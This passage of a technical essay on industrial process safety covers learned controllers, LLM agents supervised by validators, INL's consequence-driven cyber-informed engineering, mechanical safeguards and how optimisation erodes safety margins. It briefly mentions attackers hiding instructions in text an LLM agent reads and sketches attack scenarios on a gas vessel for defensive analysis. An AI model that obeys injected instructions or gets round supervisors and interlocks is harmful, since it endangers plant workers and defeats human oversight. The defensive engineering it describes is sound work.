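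The report also recommends designing the whole system to tolerate failures rather than relying only on a better AI model. It describes three designs: a simple non-AI backup that can take over or cut the power, a supervisor that can restrict the AI's actions, and a set of models that vote. Any one may be enough, depending on the application.

On the vessel, a supervisor could stop the learned controller from opening the feed valve too far. A tight limit would leave the controller little room to optimise, while a loose one might let the supervisor act too late, because pressure keeps rising while valves move. Control engineers handle this with barrier functions, which use a model of the plant to calculate when a backup must take over to keep the plant within safe limits. For example, if the supervisor needs 10 seconds to close the control valve and the pressure can rise at 30 bar a minute,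 it must act by 45 bar to avoid a trip at 50. The supervisor could reduce the demands on the trip, but if it runs in the BPCS, the tenfold cap on credit still applies.

Myklebust and colleagues show a similar design, with a limiter and a non-AI backup, for a learned program inside a safety instrumented function (SIF). They expect companies to use learned programs in SIFs only in rare cases. Doing so would require data preparation, training and monitoring for drift, which existing functional-safety standards do not cover.

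ISO and IEC are working on TS 22440, a three-part successor to TR 5469. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 in its *Artificial intelligence* project notice as a set of requirements, whereas TR 5469 is only informative. The scope still includes non-AI safety functions that protect systems using AI. A second DIN notice gives the same scope for Part 2, which will contain guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Myklebust and colleagues predicted in 2024 that certification bodies would in effect require compliance with such reports and specifications.

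CISA and its partner security agencies are firmer about language models in their December 2025 guidance. They warn that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because a model may produce plausible but false information. They also advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to update their existing safety procedures to cover the ways an AI system can fail.

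However, the guidance contains very little about safety instrumented systems. The main text mentions them only once, in a passage on automation that does not use machine learning, and does not discuss how to separate them from an AI controller. Its advice on network segmentation is mainly about the boundary between plant and business networks. An owner would have to consult IEC 61511 to find out whether a learned optimiser and a safety trip could share a logic solver.

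### Language-model agents above the safety system

Some researchers are designing language-model agents for the layer above an unchanged SIS. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them for faults that the plant's programmed responses don't cover. Normally an operator would read the alarms and procedures and look for a way to keep the plant safe without shutting it down. The agent does this instead and suggests an action, while conventional controllers keep running the valves.

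A separate validator checks each suggestion before it is carried out. If the validator rejects one, it returns the reason and the agent tries again. After a fixed number of failures, an engineered fallback takes over. Suppose a partial blockage slows the flow out of the gas vessel and the agent suggests sending gas through a second outlet. A symbolic validator can check that the outlet exists and that the plant's rules allow the change, but checking whether the pressure will fall fast enough requires a simulation, which takes longer and may be wrong if the plant has changed since engineers built the model.

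Vyas and colleagues insist that the language model must never have authority to execute an action and must remain subordinate to interlocks and the SIS. They also want a log of every decision and a clear boundary between plant and business networks, because an attacker could hide instructions in text that the agent reads. A model in the cloud suits decisions that can wait tens of seconds, but not faults that need a response in milliseconds. Their tutorial explains how to build such a system but gives no performance figures, so it doesn't show how often the validator would accept a dangerous action. That rate matters less if the trip meets the five conditions, because a dangerous action that the validator accepts will then usually cause a shutdown.

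An alternative to an independent safety system is to have a language model judge whether each command is safe. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested this on 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair had the same command, but the machine's state made it safe in one and unsafe in the other. For example, opening a tank's inlet valve was safe when the tank was 50 per cent full and unsafe at 96 per cent. A pair counted as correct only if the model allowed the safe command and denied the unsafe one.

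The researchers tested four fairly small open-weight models. They gave each model only the command, then added the safety rules, and then the machine's state. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
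| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without the state, the prompts for the safe and unsafe cases were identical, so no model could reliably tell them apart. The three correct pairs came from random variation between answers. A model that allows the command with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ in the safe case and $1-q$ in the unsafe case, so on average it gets one of the two right, whatever the value of $q$.

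Ordinary accuracy scores hid the problem. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and got 33 of 50 cases right, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and got 17. Mistral Small scored higher only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones. Adding the state made correct answers possible but did not guarantee them. Llama still denied 94 per cent of the commands, and the best model failed on two pairs.

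A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. The researchers had used the same rules to decide the correct answers, so this score is not independent evidence that the program is safe. If a rule were wrong or missing, the program and the answers would share the mistake, and the program would still score 15. The test was also small, and Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules. They ran nothing on real or simulated machinery and assumed that the hardware interlocks worked. Larger models would probably do better when given the state, so the scores in the last column are weak evidence of how the best current systems would perform.

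The finding about missing information does not depend on model size, and it suggests where to put an interlock. A filter that reads only the text of a command cannot do an interlock's job, and even one that receives the machine's state decides before the action starts. A model might correctly allow an inlet valve to open at 50 per cent, but the valve must still be closed before the tank overflows. The interlock should therefore sit below the language interface, in a safety controller that reads its own sensors continuously and closes the valve regardless of which command opened it. A filter higher up is still useful if it stops bad commands early, because the interlock then has to act less often.

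## The case for protection that cannot be reprogrammed

A safety controller usually runs software, so anyone who can change that software can change the interlock. The Triton intruders gained that ability in a working plant. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, assumes that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a plant's network will get into it. Its engineers therefore want to design plants so that no command from any computer can cause the worst accident. They would rely on the relief valve on the gas vessel, because a spring sets the pressure at which it opens, whatever program is running.

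This assumption is harsher than most owners would make about a learned controller. A badly trained program might open the wrong valve, but it is unlikely to disable the alarm first. A plant that can withstand a hostile expert with full control of its computers should also withstand a faulty program or an AI agent that an attacker has taken over.

### Four phases on the gas vessel

INL calls its method consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the process and can pay for equipment and engineering help. The team then works through four phases.

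It begins with consequence prioritisation, which ranks events by the damage they would do and leaves aside how likely an attack is. The team lists the events that would be catastrophic, drops those that no digital command could cause, and scores the rest. Each event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points for the area affected ($A$), the duration of the outage ($D$), the breadth of the attack ($B$), the loss of confidence in the system afterwards ($I$), safety ($S$) and cost ($C$). With example weights that specialists from the electricity sector chose, the score is

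$$\frac{3A+3D+3B+2I+2S+C}{70}\times 100 .$$

Freeman and colleagues apply this to a real accident that involved no attacker. A power interruption disabled the control system of a new power plant, and the oil pumps for a steam turbine did not start. The turbine lost its oil as it slowed down, which ruined its bearings and rotor and cost $42 million in repairs and lost income. The event scores 38 points out of 70, or 54 per cent.

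Suppose a rupture of the gas vessel could kill a worker and stop one unit for months. A team might score the rupture 1 for area, 5 for duration, 1 for breadth, 3 for confidence, 5 for safety and 3 for cost. The weighted total is 40 points, or 57 per cent, barely above the turbine's score. With these weights, a possible death adds at most 10 points, while a long outage adds 15. The guide lets each organisation choose its own weights, and a chemical plant would need to do so. With a safety weight of 3, the vessel scores 60 per cent and the turbine 52.

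In the system-of-systems analysis, the team maps everything that could cause the event, working backwards from the equipment an attacker would have to manipulate. On the vessel, that is the feed valve, the outlet valve and the trip. The map would include the pressure loop, the optimiser's server, the engineering workstation, the supplier's remote connection and everyone who can use them. It would also show where staff trust something without checking it, such as an update file from the supplier. A finished map would be very useful to an attacker, so the team has to limit who can see it, but INL considers it more dangerous not to make one.

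In consequence-based targeting, the team uses the map to plan an attack, working out how an attacker would get access, what actions they would take and in what order, and what would trigger those actions. For the vessel, the attacker might enter through the engineering workstation, disable the trip and freeze the displayed pressure at 40 bar. The attacker's code could then wait until the supply pressure was high before opening the feed valve and shutting the outlet. To prepare, the attacker would need a copy of the trip's program and details of the valves, and some of that information may be on a supplier's public website.

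There are many ways into the network, but any attacker who wants to rupture the vessel must keep the shutdown valve open and put in more gas than the relief valve can vent. The team can therefore concentrate on those two valves and spend less time on the possible routes to them.

In the last phase, mitigations and protections, INL uses "protections" only for measures that make the accident impossible by digital means. Measures that just make an attack harder, easier to detect or cheaper to recover from are mitigations. In INL's example, a programmable controller runs a tank's pump, and a separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the level gets too high, so an attacker cannot overfill the tank by digital means alone. The equivalent on the vessel is a pressure switch that cuts power to the shutdown valve's solenoid. An alarm that sounds when someone edits the trip's program would be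 a mitigation, because the attacker might still succeed.

### Security review of a hazard study

CCE needs a team of specialists and a lot of information. A less demanding method starts from the HAZOP that a chemical plant usually has already. *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) describes how a reviewer goes through the HAZOP's scenarios one at a time, asking whether someone in control of the plant's computers could produce the cause and defeat every safeguard. (PHA stands for process hazard analysis, the family of studies that includes HAZOP.) If at least one safeguard would still work, the reviewer moves to the next scenario. If none would, and the consequence is serious, the team either adds one that would or assigns a security level, which sets how strong the cyber defences must be.

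The International Society of Automation, in an article from ISA (2016), gives a working rule for this. Control loops, safety instrumented functions (SIFs) and operator responses to alarms are generally hackable, while mechanical devices such as relief valves are not. For the gas vessel, the rule gives these answers:

| Part of the scenario | What it depends on | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure loop opens the feed valve | Basic process control system (BPCS) | Yes |
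| Operator answers the high-pressure alarm | BPCS display and alarm | Yes |
| SIF closes the feed at 50 bar | Programmable safety controller | Yes |
| Relief valve vents the gas | Spring | No |

Marszal and McGlone reach the same conclusion about a similar vessel that separates liquid from fuel gas. An attacker could shut the gas outlet, freeze the pressure reading and silence the alarm, but could not stop the relief valve from opening.

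The oil pipeline pump station in Marszal's *Security PHA Review* slides fails the test because every safeguard in its original design depends on a computer. In his scenario, an attacker overrides the high-pressure shutdown and the operator's readings, then closes a valve downstream of the pump, and the pressure rises until the pipe bursts. Marszal suggests four possible changes: a pipe strong enough for the highest pressure the pump can produce, a relief line that returns oil to the inlet, a relay that stops the motor when its current is abnormal, and an analogue copy of the shutdown. Any one of them would let the scenario pass. If the owner makes none of them, the example assigns the station security level 3.

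Industry standards support this kind of review. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) explains that the 2016 edition added a requirement to assess the security risks of a safety instrumented system (SIS). A 2017 ISA technical report describes how to do this, including a search for scenarios in which the cause and all the barriers are hackable.

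Marszal and McGlone claim that a trained attacker with full access to a plant that passes their review could shut down the process but not physically damage the plant. This holds only for the scenarios in the HAZOP. Wright, Everett and colleagues point out in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (2025) that hazard teams often discard scenarios that need several independent failures as too unlikely. An attacker can cause all of those failures on purpose.

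On the vessel, suppose that the feed loop and the outlet loop each fail dangerously once in ten years. The chance that they fail independently within an hour of each other is

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \frac{1}{8{,}760} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{per year},$$

or about once in 440,000 years. A team could reasonably leave this out and choose a relief valve for the feed failure alone, with some gas still leaving through the outlet. But an attacker, like a learned controller, can move both valves at once. The review would record the relief valve as non-hackable and pass the vessel, even though the valve might be too small. Reviewers therefore need to check each safeguard against the worst combination of commands as well as the failure in the original study.

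Wright and colleagues also recommend giving "no or low credit" in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to any safeguard that an attacker could reach. LOPA failure rates come from normal operation and do not apply when someone is deliberately disabling the equipment. In a full attack on the vessel, only the relief valve would keep its credit, and the yes-or-no review does not assess whether one relief valve is reliable enough by itself.

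### How the devices work

A relief valve has a plug that a spring holds against an opening. When the gas pushes harder than the spring, the plug lifts and gas escapes. As the pressure falls, the spring closes the valve. If the opening has an area of 10 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 6,000 newtons, the valve opens at 60 bar. To change this pressure, someone has to turn a screw on the valve itself.

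A rupture disc is a thin sheet, usually metal, that tears along etched lines at its design pressure. It costs much less than a relief valve but cannot close again, so the vessel may lose all its gas and workers have to replace the disc before restarting. Marszal and McGlone describe a related device, the buckling pin, which holds a valve in position until the force on the valve bends the pin. The pin acts faster than a disc, workers can replace it without opening the pipework, and it can close a valve as well as open one.

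Turbines need protection against spinning too fast, because the blades can break loose. In a mechanical overspeed trip, a spring holds a small weight inside the rotating shaft. The outward force on the weight grows with the square of the speed, so a turbine running 10 per cent too fast produces 21 per cent more force. At a set speed, the weight moves outwards and strikes a lever. The lever releases a latch, and another spring shuts the steam valve.

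Hardwired relay logic can do the job of a simple safety program using electrical circuits instead of software. A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. On the vessel, the current that keeps the shutdown valve open could pass through two switches in a row, one that opens at high pressure and one that opens at high temperature. If either switch opened, the current would stop and the valve would close. Engineers can build more complicated rules by adding relays, but they have to move wires to change a rule.

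A solid-state trip amplifier can set the limit more precisely. Many transmitters report a measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the vessel's transmitter covers 0 to 80 bar, a pressure of 50 bar produces 14 milliamps. The amplifier opens a relay when this current exceeds a fixed threshold. In Marszal and McGlone's analogue copy of a digital SIF, a splitter sends the transmitter's signal to both the safety controller and the amplifier. The amplifier's relay can then cut power to the solenoid even if an attacker has reprogrammed the controller.

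The copy is only as secure as its transmitter. Many modern transmitters contain a microprocessor, and technicians can change their range over the signal wires. If an attacker made 60 bar look like 40, both the controller and the amplifier would receive a false reading. Marszal's slides specify an analogue transmitter, which avoids this. Motor relays need checking for the same weakness, because many newer models run on software and connect to a network.

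A flow-limiting orifice has no moving parts. It is a plate with a hole in it, bolted into the feed pipe. When the pressure beyond the hole is less than about half the supply pressure, gas passes through at the speed of sound and the flow reaches its maximum,

$$\dot m_{\max} = C A p_0 \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{R_s T_0}\left(\frac{2}{\gamma+1}\right)^{\frac{\gamma+1}{\gamma-1}}} .$$

Here $A$ is the area of the hole, $p_0$ and $T_0$ are the pressure and absolute temperature of the supply, $\gamma$ and $R_s$ are properties of the gas, and $C$ allows for the shape of the hole. The maximum doesn't depend on the position of any valve. Suppose a plate halves the fastest possible rise in the vessel's pressure, from 30 to 15 bar a minute. If the trip takes 45 seconds, the plate lowers the peak pressure to about 61 bar, from 72.5 bar, which is enough to rupture the vessel. The plate also limits how much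 gas the relief valve has to vent. But it restricts production at busy times, and it gives less protection if an attacker can raise the supply pressure.

### Hazards that these devices cannot cover

Marszal and McGlone argue that analogue copies can protect a plant against virtually any conceivable cyberattack. This seems too strong, because a trip amplifier compares one measurement with one fixed limit, and some hazards depend on several measurements at once. For example, the safe temperature in a batch reactor may depend on which chemicals it contains and how far they have reacted. If one recipe is safe up to 140 °C and another only up to 90 °C, a fixed trip has to act at 90 °C and would stop the first recipe unnecessarily. A programmable system can choose the limit for each recipe, but an attacker could make it use the wrong one.

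Preventing other hazards takes several actions in the right order. Before an operator relights a furnace, any leftover fuel must be blown out. Relays and timers can manage this for one burner, but the wiring becomes hard to check when many burners start and stop independently. The turbine that lost its oil needed pumps to start after the shutdown and keep running until the shaft stopped. A hardwired pressure switch could start such a pump but could not supply the electricity to run it.

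Mechanical protection can also move the danger elsewhere. If the vessel held a toxic gas, a relief valve that vented to the open air would prevent the rupture but could poison people nearby. The owner would need a scrubber or containment tank to capture the gas, and that equipment may have its own digital controls.

Because of these limits, programmable safety systems are still useful. A plant might let the safety controller set a temperature limit for each recipe and add a hardwired trip at the highest temperature any recipe can tolerate. An attacker could still ruin a batch or cause a smaller accident with a more sensitive recipe, but the hardwired trip would limit the damage with the other recipes.

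### Hidden faults, false trips and tampering

A modern safety controller tests its own circuits, while a simple amplifier can fail without any sign. Suppose the equipment in the vessel's trip develops dangerous faults at a rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour and self-diagnosis finds half of them. With an annual proof test, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.00876, as in the LOPA example. Without self-diagnosis, the PFD doubles to 0.0175 and the trip drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Technicians could restore the original figure by testing every six months. Owners can avoid most of this loss by keeping the digital trip and adding the analogue one alongside it. The digital system can also monitor the amplifier through a connection that only carries signals out of the amplifier, and warn staff when their outputs differ.

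An amplifier's trip threshold can drift as its components age. If engineers set the analogue trip at 53 bar and it takes 20 seconds to act, the pressure peaks at 63 bar in the worst case. The setting would have to drift upwards by 7 bar, or 1.4 milliamps, before the vessel could rupture at 70 bar. Annual calibration should reveal a drift that large unless it happens quickly. Downward drift is safer but stops production unnecessarily.

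Any extra device that can shut a plant down adds false trips. If the digital and analogue trips each cause one false trip in 20 years, the plant will have about one every ten years. Setting the analogue trip a few bar higher lets the digital one deal with ordinary pressure rises, but this doesn't help when the amplifier fails. Engineers can use three amplifiers and trip only when two agree, but then there is more equipment to buy and test. None of these devices prevents an attacker from stopping production.

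Cost matters less for the simplest devices. US state laws require relief valves on nearly all pressure vessels, and Marszal and McGlone say that reviewers need to add new safeguards less often than people expect. This may well be true of pressure hazards, but Marszal runs a consultancy that advises plants on such safeguards, and figures from independent reviews would strengthen the claim. Rewiring a large plant's whole safety system would be far more expensive. CCE avoids this by concentrating on the worst events. Freeman and colleagues also ask for a cost-benefit analysis, because any change can introduce new risks. A badly installed splitter, for instance, could disable the digital trip as well as the analogue one.

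Someone inside the plant can defeat a mechanical device with ordinary tools. They can tighten a relief valve's spring, close a valve beneath it or connect a wire around a relay. INL also assumes the attacker has physical access, so a float switch or relief valve cannot make a plant safe against every attacker INL considers. INL claims only that the attacker would fail by digital means alone. That protection still helps, because an attacker would have to send someone to each plant instead of using a program to attack many at once. Locks, seals and regular inspections make tampering harder.

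A computer can also persuade someone to do the work. CCE's targeting phase considers people who help an attacker without knowing it. Marszal's slides describe a valve that someone opens by hand as "not hackable yet". If an AI assistant writes maintenance instructions, a wrong setting in a work order could lead a technician to adjust the relief valve incorrectly. Having a second person check the setting against original design documents that the assistant cannot access would reduce this risk.

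### Diverse backup in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has the longest record of dealing with faults in digital protection. Reactors have several copies of each protection channel so that one can fail without disabling the function. But copies that run the same software can all fail in the same way at the same time. Adding another identical copy would do little to prevent this, as with the vessel's two-channel trip.

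In 1979, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an assessment of this problem in a computer-based protection system for a reactor design called RESAR-414. The current US guidance, Revision 9 of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), describes how NRC staff should evaluate a plant's defence in depth and diversity against common-cause failures caused by hidden design defects. Diversity means using different equipment or methods for the same purpose, so that one mistake is less likely to disable both. The document is guidance for reviewers, so it has less force than a regulation. An earlier edition explains that software errors could defeat the redundancy that separate hardware provides.

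According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), regulators in different countries all recognise the need for defence in depth and diversity, but they accept different ways of showing that a plant has enough. Their agreement supports backing up identical digital channels with a different system. It gives less support to requiring that the backup contain no software. A second digital system from another supplier could protect against an accidental programming error in the first. But an attacker who reached both could reprogram both, and only a backup outside their reach, such as a hardwired circuit, would still work.

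### The US programme and its results

CCE is part of a wider effort. In its national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) asked energy companies to consider attacks throughout the design of a system. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* (2023) tells engineers to work out what a sophisticated attacker could do and to look for design changes that limit or remove the consequences. The department says the programme has since moved from a strategy to an industry-led practice.

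Its recent documents mostly explain how to apply the idea. Wright and colleagues compared six methods of hazard analysis, including HAZOP and LOPA, with the programme's twelve principles. No method covered more than seven, and none dealt with the security of suppliers or with an organisation's culture. All six assumed that safety controls work and that nobody can alter them. The report offers only a starting point for changing the methods. *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) sets out steps for new and existing systems, from defining a system's purpose to choosing mitigations. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (2025) adds checklists and ways for state governments to work with utilities. In March 2026, the Energy Department office that sponsors the programme was preparing its first strategic plan (Miller,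 2026, *DOE to lay out strategy for protecting energy sector from cyberattacks*).

There is much less evidence that the method improves real plants. According to R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, CCE was "transformationally effective" in pilots with a large electric utility and a national security platform. The listing is promotional and doesn't identify any valve, relay or procedure that either organisation changed. Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) describes further work with the US Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense on sites that attackers are likely to target.

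By 2019 there had been many attacks on industrial control systems but little physical damage, although the Aurora test had shown that a cyberattack could cause it. Marszal and McGlone credit the mechanical safeguards that most plants already had. Those safeguards probably helped, but few attackers may have had the skill or the wish to cause an explosion. To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases in which an attacker tried to cause damage and a mechanical device stopped it. Owners have good reason to keep such cases secret, along with the results of CCE pilots, because a detailed account would show other attackers where the plant had been weak.

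## The case that optimisation uses up the margin the safety layers assume

A relief valve or hardwired trip keeps its setting whatever happens to the plant's software, but the owner chooses how close to that setting the plant runs. Running closer is usually more profitable, and a better controller makes it possible. The objection is that engineers relied on this margin when they assumed, in the safety calculation, that operators would have a certain time to respond to an alarm and that the trip would seldom have to act. An optimiser that reduces the margin can therefore weaken the plant's protection even if no device fails and nobody attacks the plant.

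### Why the most profitable setpoint is near a limit

Output or energy use often improves steadily as a pressure or temperature rises, until the equipment reaches a limit. The best setpoint would be that limit, but measurements fluctuate, so engineers leave a gap below it. In *Justify improved control via process economics* (Control Global, 2025), R. Russell Rhinehart, a retired engineer and academic, explains how better control narrows this gap.

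Rhinehart's example is a distillation column whose equipment can withstand a pressure of 38.5 (he gives no units). Its engineers want to stay below 37.5, and because the pressure swings by about 2 either way, they choose a setpoint of 35.5. The pressure therefore sometimes falls to 33.5, and this low point limits how much vapour the column can carry. At lower pressure the same mass of vapour takes up more room and moves faster, until it carries so much liquid upwards that the column floods. Steadier control lets the engineers raise the setpoint, so the lowest pressure becomes about 36. Rhinehart says the column can then carry about 25 per cent more vapour. This seems high, since the square-root relation he describes would give about 4 per cent if the pressures are absolute, but even a few per cent is worth a lot to a large plant.

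Fluctuation explains only part of the gap. McMillan (2013), in *How to Improve Setpoints in Industrial Processes*, says that in his experience operators' caution moves the setpoint further than variability does. McBul, of OQ Specialty Chemicals in Oman, describes the "comfort zone" that operators keep between the plant and its limits. Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips* calls the margin that an operator adds after an incident a "neglected opportunity" for profit. Some of this caution is probably unnecessary, but it may also be a plant's only protection against a problem that its designers missed and nobody wrote down.

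A learned optimiser is more likely than a conventional controller to use up margin, because its training rewards lower cost and only the constraints its designers set keep it away from the limits. Bloor and colleagues' training problem allows the plant to leave its permitted range with a small probability $\delta$ at each step. Suppose designers make the vessel's 50 bar trip point the limit, with $\delta$ at 0.001 and a step of one minute. If the pressure follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 bar, the optimiser can hold the average pressure at 49.2 bar. The constraint would then permit 526 minutes a year above the trip point, although the trip would shut the plant down long before the total reached that.

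### Moving the gas vessel's setpoint

A more careful owner might still give up a lot of margin. Suppose the vessel runs at 45 bar, and a learned controller halves the variation in its pressure. The owner responds by raising the setpoint to 48 bar and the alarm to 49.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 45 bar | 48 bar |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 bar | 0.25 bar |
| Alarm | 47 bar | 49 bar |
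| Trip | 50 bar | 50 bar |
| Time from alarm to trip if pressure rises 0.25 bar a minute | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Smallest sudden upset that causes a trip | 5 bar | 2 bar |

The alarm is four standard deviations above the setpoint in both cases, so noise will set it off no more often than before unless the new controller makes the pressure fluctuate faster. But in a slow pressure rise the operator now has a third of the time to act that they had before, and upsets of between 2 and 5 bar, which the vessel used to absorb, now shut it down. The change could still easily pass for an improvement in safety, because the trip setting is the same and the pressure trace looks calmer.

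A short formula shows where the 3 bar came from. Let $v$ be the rate of a slow pressure rise, $t$ the time the operator needs between alarm and trip, and $k$ the number of standard deviations $\sigma$ between setpoint and alarm. The highest setpoint that meets both requirements is

$$p_{\text{set}} = p_{\text{trip}} - vt - k\sigma .$$

With $v$ at 0.25 bar a minute, $t$ at 12 minutes and $k$ at 4, this gives 50 − 3 − 2 = 45 bar. Halving $\sigma$ raises it to 46 bar. Better control therefore justified 1 bar of the increase, and the owner gained the other 2 by cutting the operator's time.

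### The effect on the risk calculation

In the layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for this vessel, the rupture frequency was $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ a year, just below the target of $10^{-6}$. That figure included a tenfold reduction for the operator's response to the alarm. Four minutes may be too short for the operator to notice the alarm, find the cause and cut the feed. If so, the team has to remove the reduction. The table also shows a worse case, in which initiating events become ten times as frequent.

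| Case | Initiating events per year | Demands on the trip per year | Ruptures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.1 | 0.01 | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| No credit for the operator | 0.1 | 0.1 | $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| No credit, and ten times the initiating events | 1 | 1 | $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The worst case is 88 times the target, but the tenfold increase in demands is assumed, and it should count only events in which the pressure would keep rising until the vessel burst. A 3 bar upset that dies away by itself takes the pressure from 48 to 51 bar and causes a trip, but the vessel can stand 70 bar and would survive even if the trip failed. Many of the new demands may be like this. Such demands still stop production and wear the shutdown valve, and each restart has hazards of its own, but they add much less to the risk of rupture than the table implies.

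The loss of the operator's credit matters only for slow faults, such as a feed valve that creeps open. If the valve jams wide open and the pressure rises at 15 bar a minute, the operator has too little time to help under either the old settings (12 seconds between alarm and trip) or the new ones (4 seconds).

The trip works as well as before, because the peak pressure depends on the trip point and not on the setpoint. With the feed wide open and the outlet shut, the pressure rises by at most 30 bar a minute, so a trip that acts in 20 seconds holds the peak to 60 bar. The danger is that managers will raise the trip setting to avoid frequent shutdowns. With the trip at 55 bar, the same rise would take the pressure to 65 bar, only 5 bar below rupture.

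### When demands become frequent

LOPA estimates risk by multiplying the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD). This overstates the risk once demands come about as often as proof tests, because each hidden fault can let through only one demand before staff discover and repair it.

With a test every year and a demand every month, the simple product is 12 × 0.00876, or 0.105 failures a year, which is impossible because the trip develops only 0.0175 hidden faults a year. Even at one demand a year, the product is about a third too high. Correcting this overestimate reduces the worst case in the table from $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$ to about $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$ ruptures a year.

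In high-demand operation, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 1 covers rates of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, and SIL 2 covers $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. The vessel's trip has a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, so the same equipment that met SIL 2 when demands were rare meets only SIL 1 when they are frequent. Testing every six months instead of every year halves the number of failures if demands are rare, but prevents only 9 per cent of them if demands are monthly, so the owner would have to reduce the demands, buy more reliable equipment or add a second channel.

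### Drift towards the boundary

The vessel's owner made one large change, but margins can also disappear through many small ones. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes work as taking place inside three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure, and workers push it away from unacceptable workload. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and they keep the ones that save money or effort. Over time, work drifts towards the limit of safe performance.

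Several layers of protection can make the drift harder to notice, because if someone weakens one layer, the others still prevent an accident. On the gas vessel, a process engineer might raise the setpoint, a control-room manager might raise the alarm to avoid nuisance warnings, and a maintenance manager might stretch the proof test from one year to two. Each change would save money immediately. Together they would increase the calculated rupture frequency twentyfold, because the operator credit would be lost and the trip's PFD would double, but the vessel would probably still run for decades without a rupture.

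Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge. People in charge of cargo, passengers, schedules and ship design had each made decisions that seemed reasonable to them, and none could see how the decisions combined. He concluded from this and other accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, that competitive pressure had moved the organisations towards disaster. However, he worked backwards from accidents, and to know how dangerous this drift is, researchers would also have to study organisations that came under the same pressure and had no accident.

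His account concerns people and companies, so applying it to software extends it. A learned optimiser could follow the same cost gradient by trying thousands of variations on a simulator before it changes the real plant. It would not get tired or cut corners to save effort, but it could reach the edge of its permitted range in days, where a company might have taken years.

Rasmussen expects people to use up any extra margin, so he does not simply recommend larger ones. He warns that an improvement can reduce safety if it shrinks the room to recover, such as the 4 minutes between the vessel's alarm and trip. But he also suggests that running close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he calls for visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

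### Layers that depend on the same assumption

Nancy Leveson of MIT objects to the way engineers think about layers. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that traditional methods treat an accident as a chain of failures and try to break the chain with barriers. In her view, accidents in complex plants increasingly happen when every part does what its designers intended. She would treat safety as a control problem, in which the whole organisation has to keep the plant within limits.

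Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid level in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. None of the protective devices had failed. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

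Optimisation played no part in that accident, but moving the vessel's setpoint could undermine a safety study in a similar way. If $s$ is the setpoint, the rupture frequency is

$$f(s) = F(s) \times P_{\text{operator}}(s) \times P_{\text{relief}} \times P_{\text{trip}} .$$

A higher setpoint can increase the frequency $F$ of initiating events and the chance that the operator responds too late, but LOPA treats both as fixed numbers. A check for common-cause failures would miss this link, because the alarm and trip could have separate sensors, wiring and power supplies and still lose margin together.

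Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends the Swiss cheese model against Leveson's criticism. The model represents layers of defence as slices with holes, and accidents as the result of holes lining up. Hopkins says Leveson wrongly treats it as a row of falling dominoes, whereas in the model the next barrier normally holds when one fails. He accepts that real barriers are often not fully independent, but does not consider this a fault of the model. His defence works for LOPA if the team repeats the calculation at 48 bar with new values for the operator and the initiating events, but the result is misleading if a company moves the setpoint and keeps the old values.

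### Operator skill and time at risk

Optimisation can also change other values in the calculation. CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Under a learned controller, an operator who used to adjust the vessel's pressure every day might do so only in emergencies. The LOPA study's PFD of 0.1 would then be based on an operator with more practice than the one now on shift.

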